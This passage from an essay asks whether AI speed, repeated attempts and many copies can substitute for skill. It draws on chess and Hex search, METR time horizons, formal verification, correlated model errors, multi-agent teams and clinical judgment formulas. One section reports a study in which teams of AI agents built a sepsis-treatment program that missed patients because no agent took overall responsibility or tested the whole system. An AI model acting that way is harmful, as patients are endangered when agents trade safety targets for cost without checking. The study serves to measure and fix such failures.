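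At 80 points per doubling, a 50-fold speed-up adds about 450 points, roughly the lead that Zhang and colleagues' first chess model had over the best players it learned from. Each further 450 points takes another 50-fold increase, so someone who wants 900 points needs to think 2,500 times as long. Chess fits fairly well with an argument Yudkowsky described, that most interesting tasks in computer science require exponentially more computing power for steady gains in performance. In his scheme, this argument supports the view that AI progress will fizzle out.

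Training can substitute for some of this thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search during a game to play equally well. This trade-off held until the better-trained program was hardly searching at all.

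At the same rate of exchange, a program that can search 50 times as much could match one with about 28 times its training. This is useful to somebody whose system has stopped improving at the human level. But Jones used boards of at most 9 by 9 cells, and a Hex program has the complete rules of the game. If it searched for long enough, it would find the best move, however poor its initial judgement. In the terms of the table above, it can solve every problem in the set. We can therefore learn a lot from games about how much time it takes to replace skill, but very little about problems that the less skilled worker would never solve.

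### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models can use extra time without a list of legal moves to search through. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their program added the word "Wait" so that it continued. On 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems. The gains had flattened out by the time the program had added "Wait" six times, and adding it too often could make the model repeat itself.

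Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), partly with very easy questions. In one, a person has an apple and an orange and the model has to say how many fruits that makes, but the text also mentions a 61% probability that the apple is a particular variety. Claude models were more likely to be distracted by such details when they reasoned for longer. When predicting students' grades from their habits, some models began sensibly with hours of study, but gave more weight to habits that mattered less as they kept reasoning. Showing them a few solved examples largely corrected this.

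These were 2025 models, and developers have had time to fix their particular weaknesses, but the likely cause is more general. A chess program that searches longer checks its ideas against the rules, while a model that reasons longer may have only its own earlier sentences to check against. If it can't tell good ideas from bad ones, it will just produce more of both when given more time. The Go network that Yudkowsky described to Christiano levels off for the same reason.

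### Agents and people against the clock

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared people and AI agents under different time limits. The test has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip. Scores depend on how much a solution improves on the starting point, so there is nearly always room to score higher. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, and the agents were built on the best models of the time.

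| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which explains their early lead, but they gained much less from each further hour. This fits the idea that a less skilled worker's disadvantage grows with the length of the job. The experts seem to have used their later hours to understand the problem better, while the agents did best when the researchers split the agents' time among many short attempts.

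Agents have improved enormously since then, and METR now follows their progress with a different measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when an AI agent has an even chance of completing it. METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve to the agent's results. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the horizon, the chance of success is roughly

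$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half.

METR warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can keep working. An agent may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. The tasks also have to be hard to split up. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, whereas debugging a complex system can be a long task if every repair uncovers a new fault. So the horizon measures something close to Yudkowsky's serial depth.

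GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It looks as if some of these tasks were solvable for GPT-5 and others were not. However, METR gives each agent only six runs per task, so GPT-5 might occasionally succeed on some of the tasks it always failed if it had more runs.

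In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, wrote that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had completed nearly every task in the test. METR (2026) had just expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. It now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

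The increase from two hours to twelve came from new models, not from letting GPT-5 work six times as long. The rising horizon is therefore mostly evidence that skill has improved, even though METR expresses it in hours. It still weakens the objection that agents are good only for short jobs, which was a fair reading of *RE-Bench* in 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, covers work that matters for developing AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.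 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

People who doubt the value of quantity would predict a result like the zero score on designing tests. The score doesn't prove that more time would be useless, since one of the next hundred designs might be good. But a model that can't recognise a useful design couldn't pick which one to hand in, so METR's staff would have to read them all.

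Results from inside AI companies are also less impressive than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates differed greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

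Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such figures to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine and six hours respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to each project. An expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster, so a job that METR counts as ten hours might take one hour at OpenAI. That still leaves a factor of three or four to explain. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

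### A job that was too slow to start

Speed helps most where a correct answer is easy to recognise and the only obstacle is the amount of work. A good example is formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Few people have ever used formal verification, because it took so long.

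The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, which is more work than most software projects could ever take on.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude had help from Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. A typical proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

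The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This exaggerates the saving, because people write more compact proofs and the seL4 team proved far more than that its program won't crash. But even a hundredth of that figure would be 180 person-years of expert work on libraries that nobody had been paying to verify. The libraries are also separate jobs, so Anthropic could have copies of Claude work on them in parallel, and the result isn't due to speed alone.

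Claude did not have to be a better logician than the seL4 team for this to work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because their mistakes hardly matter: a small program rejects every invalid proof, and the model tries again. A worker with this kind of check can turn time into correct results much as a Hex program does, and it can always tell whether a longer attempt has made things worse.

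Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows the same advantage on a single long job. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, but nobody had translated a full proof into a form a computer could check. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic had expected this to take several years. After several failed attempts, its agents did it in 11 days, with only occasional guidance from people. They proved about 30,300 smaller theorems in the process. Many of these must have depended on earlier ones, so extra workers alone could not have shortened the job indefinitely. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic asked to look at the result, called it an extraordinary achievement. The agents did years' worth of careful work, using ideas that Wiles and other mathematicians had already supplied.

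The *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that before software can be verified, somebody must write a specification of how the application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it. A faster prover can check the code against the specification in hours instead of years, but if the designers have overlooked a way to attack the program, the proof will not protect against it.

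## Whether many copies add up

A developer with a hundred copies of an AI system can give each copy its own job, have them all try the same problem and keep the best answer, or divide one large job among them. How much the copies help depends on which option the developer chooses.

On separate jobs, output grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, because the copies don't have to cooperate. The main difference from hiring more people is how mistakes are distributed. Suppose ten thousand lawyers each write one contract, and each has an independent 1% chance of forgetting a new rule. About a hundred contracts will be wrong. If ten thousand copies of one system share a single 1% chance, usually every contract is right, but one time in a hundred they are all wrong. The average number of wrong contracts is the same, but an insurer would much prefer to cover the lawyers because their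 losses vary less.

Copies that work on the same problem or share a large job have to achieve something that one copy can't, and it is much less clear that they add up.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success. A hundred independent attempts all fail with probability $0.98^{100}$, so their coverage is

$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

The hundred answers therefore include at least one correct answer 87% of the time. But on average only two are correct, so a user who picks one at random is right 2% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

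A reliable checker solves this problem. If a program can test every answer and reject the wrong ones, the user gets the full 87%. Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through 2% of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
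| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 51% | 2% |

With ten attempts, the flaw hardly matters, because a wrong answer rarely gets past the checker. With a hundred, about two wrong answers get past it along with the two correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that an imperfect checker works almost as well as a perfect one for small numbers of attempts, but that success eventually reaches a ceiling that adding copies can't raise. Using a more skilled system does raise the ceiling. With the same flawed checker, a system with a 20% chance of success per attempt would reach about 93%.

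In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of problems solved by at least one attempt grows with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models they tested are very old by now, but later studies have found the same pattern. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o, and cost less than a third as much.

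On mathematics problems, the researchers had an answer key, but the model had no way to verify its answers. Going from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000 raised a small Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the final answer was chosen by a vote among the attempts or by another model's scores, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Both methods often failed to select a correct answer that the model had produced.

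The Pythia family of models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models had seen too little code in training. On the mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models went from solving 0.27% to 57% over the same number of attempts, although many of those problems have short answers that a weak model could sometimes guess.

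The average success rate isn't enough to predict how much repetition will help. Imagine two models that each succeed on 2% of their attempts. One has a 2% chance on every problem, so with a hundred attempts at each, it would solve about 87% of them at least once. The other always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest, so more attempts don't help it.

Real models are somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the Pythia mathematics results and found that, on each problem, the chance of every attempt failing fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Progress across the whole set was much slower, because some problems had a tiny chance of success and took an enormous number of attempts. Suppose that success takes about ten attempts on one problem, a hundred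 on the next, a thousand on the next, and so on. Each tenfold increase in copies then brings one more problem within reach. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li reported, about two more problems would come within reach every three years.

Copies can still make up for a good deal of missing skill when a checker exists. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested this on tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer, with a program to check each result. A small model, Tmax-9B, solved 84.0% of the tasks in one benchmark when it had 32 attempts at each, while GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, solved 72.8% in a single attempt. On another benchmark, the same comparison gave about equal scores. But when both models had 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 was 8 points ahead on the first benchmark, compared with almost 18 when both had one. So a developer can catch up with a more skilled rival by running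 more copies, but falls behind again if the rival runs more copies too.

Many jobs come without a checker, so developers ask the model to write one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found three problems when models write tests for their own programs. Sometimes the rule for choosing a program made poor use of the test results. Sometimes correct and incorrect programs behaved identically on the tests, so even the best possible rule left accuracy as much as 18.6 points below coverage. Sometimes the model produced no correct program at all, as with 57% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even after 500 attempts. Any one of those tasks could still have a success rate of up to about 0.6% per attempt, so many more attempts might solve some of them.

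The same gap appears when a model has to find the right place to click on a screen. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found that eight attempts raised coverage by 5 to 11 points over the model's single best guess, but choosing the most central of the eight places changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Without a checker, the usual solution is to let the copies vote. This worked for the models of weak chess players because the players' blunders were all different. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% with about 64 attempts, but more attempts hardly helped, even though at least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems.

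The vote stalled because a large enough vote returns the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among a few copies will sometimes be right by luck, but a vote among a million will look very convincing and almost certainly be wrong.

Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. Suppose $n$ copies each estimate what a legal claim is worth. Let the variance of each copy's error be $s^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two copies' errors, so that $r$ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds up $n$ terms for the copies themselves and $n(n-1)$ terms for the pairs:

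$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2\right] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

As $n$ grows, the part with $n$ underneath disappears and $s^2 r$ remains. The average of $m$ independent workers would have a variance of $s^2/m$, so $n$ correlated copies are worth

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent workers, a hundred are worth 3.26, and a million are worth 3.33. No number of copies can get past $1/r$.

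Several groups have tried to measure how large $r$ is in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, developers won't be able to rely on mixing several companies' best models to get independent opinions.

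*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly different models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

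Kohli's corresponding figure for human judges was 5.79, so people seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. However, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, which may favor the human judges. A crowd of people has some protection against shared mistakes that a crowd of copies lacks.

These nine models differed from one another, whereas *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looked at two models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The errors of identical copies are presumably even more correlated. Kohli and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* both found that rewording the instructions doesn't solve the problem.

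A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the best single model scored 90.5%. The majority vote scored 84.3%, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

But a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges checked labels for online shopping. By the same formula, the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet it beat each of its members. Judges from the same family of models shared more errors than judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. This suggests that a developer who wants a reliable vote should add models from other families before making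 many more copies of one model.

### Splitting a problem among people

Shared mistakes matter less when each copy does a different part of the job, because the copies aren't voting on the same answer. The hard part is dividing the job so that the parts fit together again. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether this is possible for hard thinking, and Ought, a research organisation, tried it with people.

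In a 2020 experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews, some of them valid and some not. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. Together they could catch some of the false arguments, because false claims tended to need an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method fragile even for arguments only a few steps long. Judging an argument that someone else has divided into steps is also much easier than dividing up an unsolved problem.

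John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people can't, in general, break problems into parts that others can solve separately. He accepts that this works for some problems, such as running production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products. But a plan that keeps dividing a problem into smaller parts needs every part to be divisible. If a job has a thousand parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are is about 37%.

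Wentworth also worries that very large groups could pass persuasive messages to the top whether or not they are true, even if everyone means well. Somebody deep in the organisation might ignore the question they were given and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each level will send it up to the next. A larger group produces more such messages, so the ones that reach the top are likely to be more persuasive.

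Wentworth was deliberately one-sided, and his readers objected. One said that groups obviously accomplish things that individuals can't, and that the benefits of a larger company regularly outweigh its bureaucracy. Another argued that human organisations waste so much effort because their members want different things. Employees exaggerate their own contributions, for example, and copies of one well-meaning person would have less reason to. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. Even people with identical goals have to find out how much work a request would make for a colleague.

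A 1999 chess game is a good example of how much a crowd can do. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over the internet and chose each of their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

Nearly all the voters would have lost quickly on their own, so the team was far stronger than its typical member. But the voters had help from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the team's official advisers. She gathered analysis from other strong players and recommended moves, and the voters followed her advice on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. The crowd supplied ideas and checked variations, and Krush could combine them because she understood the whole position. The game fits Wentworth's view better than the size of the crowd suggests, though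 it also shows that a group can do much better than a vote if someone capable organises its work.

### Teams of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT compared single agents with teams, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same computing budget as the single agent.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63%, because one member could look up regulations while others searched for news or company accounts. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams only 17% to 35%. To make a wall, for example, an agent had to look up the recipe, put six stones in a grid and craft the result. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe,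 another to check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third to do the only necessary work. On repairs to real software, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of whether to divide a fixed amount of work, but not of what happens when a developer adds more copies. Each team member had fewer steps than the single agent, a limit that a developer with millions of copies wouldn't have to impose. Without that limit, the extra copies would probably do less harm on the Minecraft tasks, though it is hard to see how they would help.

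Larger teams also have more coordinating to do. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to talk, 32 agents form 496, and a million form about 500 billion. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which warns that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones. The total rose throughout, so larger teams made the applications more expensive to build. Token counts don't show whether those teams finished sooner or wrote better software, which might have justified the expense.

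Some problems arise in teams even when every member is competent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

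A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, usually chose differently from a single agent running on that model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its members' skill.

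Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each programmer focused on its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

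Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety goals for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them and could change anybody's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent.

These results reflect the teams' priorities more than their ability, since a program that misses more patients also spends less on treatment. They do support Wentworth on one point. The agents were copies of one model working towards the same stated goals, with no careers to protect, and things still went wrong because nobody was in overall charge.

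### What copies can do that colleagues can't

A good reply from people who expect copies to add up is that human teams, and AI teams modelled on them, don't use the advantages that copies have. A developer can duplicate its best worker instead of hiring the next best. It can also wait until one copy understands a job and then duplicate that copy, as Hanson's software developer does after outlining a program. Copies might also share a memory, so they wouldn't have to explain their findings to one another.

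The evidence for duplicating the best worker is fairly direct. In the Colombian law test, using the best model alone would have worked better than polling all fifteen. But fourteen more copies of that model would add little to its 90.5%, because they would mostly repeat its mistakes. Fifty thousand copies of Krush could have analysed far more positions than Krush and her helpers did, but they might all have missed the same idea. Duplicating the best worker raises the quality of each member but makes the group less varied, so it helps most when the copies do separate jobs or a checker can catch what they miss.

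There is less evidence about shared memory. Kim, Gu and colleagues argue that a single agent has an advantage because everything it has learned is in one place, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. If so, better shared memory should help. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments could read the same files but not one another's reasoning or conversations, so their failures don't show how a team with a common memory would behave. The safety document was a small step toward a common memory. On its own it helped modestly, apparently by making the programmers more cautious, but it didn't make them more likely to test the whole program.

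Neither study tried starting a team from an agent that had already learned the job. Doing so could save each sepsis programmer from having to work out what the whole system is for, and it would be fairly easy to test.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is probably the best example so far of AI agents successfully dividing up a large intellectual job. Each smaller theorem had an exact statement and a checked proof, so an agent could use it without knowing how another agent had proved it. But those agents started from an argument that mathematicians had already found, while Byrnes's million researchers would have to find their own argument before they could divide up the work.

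## Whether machines are steadier than the people they imitate

A machine that imitates a skilled worker shares that worker's blind spots, but it may not have the worker's bad days. Experts often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a study published in 2007, Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen asked seven experienced software developers to estimate how long 60 programming jobs would take. Six of the jobs came up twice over three months, and a developer's two estimates for the same job differed by 71% on average. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this occasion noise. In one of their many other examples, 22 physicians examined the same 13 X-ray images of arteries twice, some months apart, and disagreed with their own earlier assessments between 63% and 92% of the time.

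### Hungry judges

Fatigue is an obvious likely cause of human inconsistency, and the best-known evidence for it comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session, but this fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier answer of refusing.

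That explanation requires the order of the cases to have nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and court and prison staff, and learned that the order was not random. The boards usually heard prisoners without a lawyer at the end of a session, and these prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took lawyers into account, but they didn't report how much smaller it became. Lawyers can't be the whole explanation, because even if every prisoner heard at the end of a session had no lawyer, about 15% of them should still have succeeded.

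Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never gets tired or hungry but avoids starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. With five minutes left, the simulated judge would have time for 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones. Since 36% of rulings were favourable overall, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would end favourably. The simulation produced a drop in favourable rulings about as large as the one in the real data. However, it assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance.

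A much larger American study, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), found a much smaller effect. It examined about 96,000 hearings at which 41 judges decided whether to release people before trial. After allowing for differences between the cases, it found that release rates fell by about six percentage points in the hours before lunch and before dinner. But the rates stayed flat for the rest of the shift instead of recovering after the meal, which is hard to explain by hunger. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect.

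*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) warns that people often cite the hungry judges as a reason to bring AI into the courts, which makes any machine look good by comparison. A machine's freedom from hunger and fatigue probably makes a difference of a few percentage points in a courtroom, rather than sixty. The software developers' estimates suggest that people vary a great deal for other reasons, and that most of the gain from a steadier worker would come from reducing that variation.

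### A formula made from an expert

Consistency can make judgments more accurate even if nobody learns anything new about the subject. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, imagined a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre whose ratings of callers have a correlation of 0.40 with what the callers later do. (A correlation of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.) Could anyone raise that to 0.50 without collecting data on what happened to the callers? If the psychologist's ratings are a steady opinion plus random wobble, and two ratings of the same caller have a correlation of $\rho$, removing the wobble raises the accuracy from $r$ to

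$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The psychologist would reach 0.50 if $\rho$ were 0.64.

Goldberg tested the idea on the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. They had read 11 personality test scores for each of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the scores that best reproduced their ratings. He built these formulas only to imitate the psychologists, without using the patients' real diagnoses. He then compared both the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' results with the diagnoses.

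| Who or what made the judgments | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Best formula copied from a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Typical copied formula | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. This was a hard test for the formulas because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a simple weighted sum would miss.

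The gain was small because a formula loses something as well. Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts. Let $G$ be the agreement between the judge's weights and the best weights, $R_e$ the accuracy of the best weights, and $R_s$ how closely the judge keeps to a weighted sum. Let $n$ be the accuracy that comes from insights no weighted sum can capture. Then

$$\text{judge} = G R_e R_s + n, \qquad \text{formula} = G R_e.$$

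For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $n$ was about 0.05. The formula should therefore score 0.31 and the psychologist about 0.29, which matches the measured values apart from rounding. Removing the psychologist's inconsistency added 0.07, but removing their subtler insights lost about 0.05 of that. An AI system that learned those insights and applied them consistently would keep the whole 0.07.

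Later research found larger gains. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined five decades of studies, covering about 320,000 judgments in 259 settings. On average, the judges' judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and formulas fitted to those judgments had a correlation of 0.64. The formulas' advantage was greater when the judges had less expertise and no opportunity to learn the task. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from the same judgments used to fit them, so 0.64 is probably a little too high. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier summaries of this kind for not properly correcting for measurement error.

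It may not even matter much whose weights a formula uses. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes an attempt to predict how professors would later rate graduate students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the quality of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. The equal weights weren't copied from an expert, so an expert's main contribution in such cases may be to choose which facts to consider. Most of the remaining accuracy comes from combining those facts the same way every time.

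### Copying the wobble too

Goldberg's formulas were consistent because a weighted sum always gives the same answer for the same scores. A language model trained on a psychologist's ratings would also reproduce the psychologist's inconsistency, unless its developers lowered the sampling temperature, as Zhang and colleagues did with their chess models.

On some tasks, steadiness is almost the only way for a machine to beat people. Cunningham points out that a sentence means whatever most people take it to mean, so no machine can understand ordinary English better than people collectively do. A machine can still outscore an individual reader who sometimes misreads a sentence, if the machine doesn't.

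Rating patients is a single step, though, while today's AI agents take hundreds of steps as they search files, run programs and talk to customers. A small difference early on, such as a customer's choice of words, can make two runs of the same job diverge. An agent may therefore do the job well one time and badly the next, even at a low temperature.

### Succeeding every time

Suppose an agent handles a refund correctly 90% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it gets the refund right in all of eight attempts is

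$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%.$$

Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all $k$ attempts pass^k. As $k$ grows, pass^k falls, while coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, rises. Coverage suits a mathematician with a proof checker, who can discard the failed attempts. A shop that handles thousands of refunds has to deal with every failure, so pass^k is closer to what it needs to measure.

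The company Sierra introduced the measure in 2024 with tau-bench, a test in which an agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and updates a database, and a program checks whether the database ends up correct. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but it completed fewer than 25% of them eight times out of eight.

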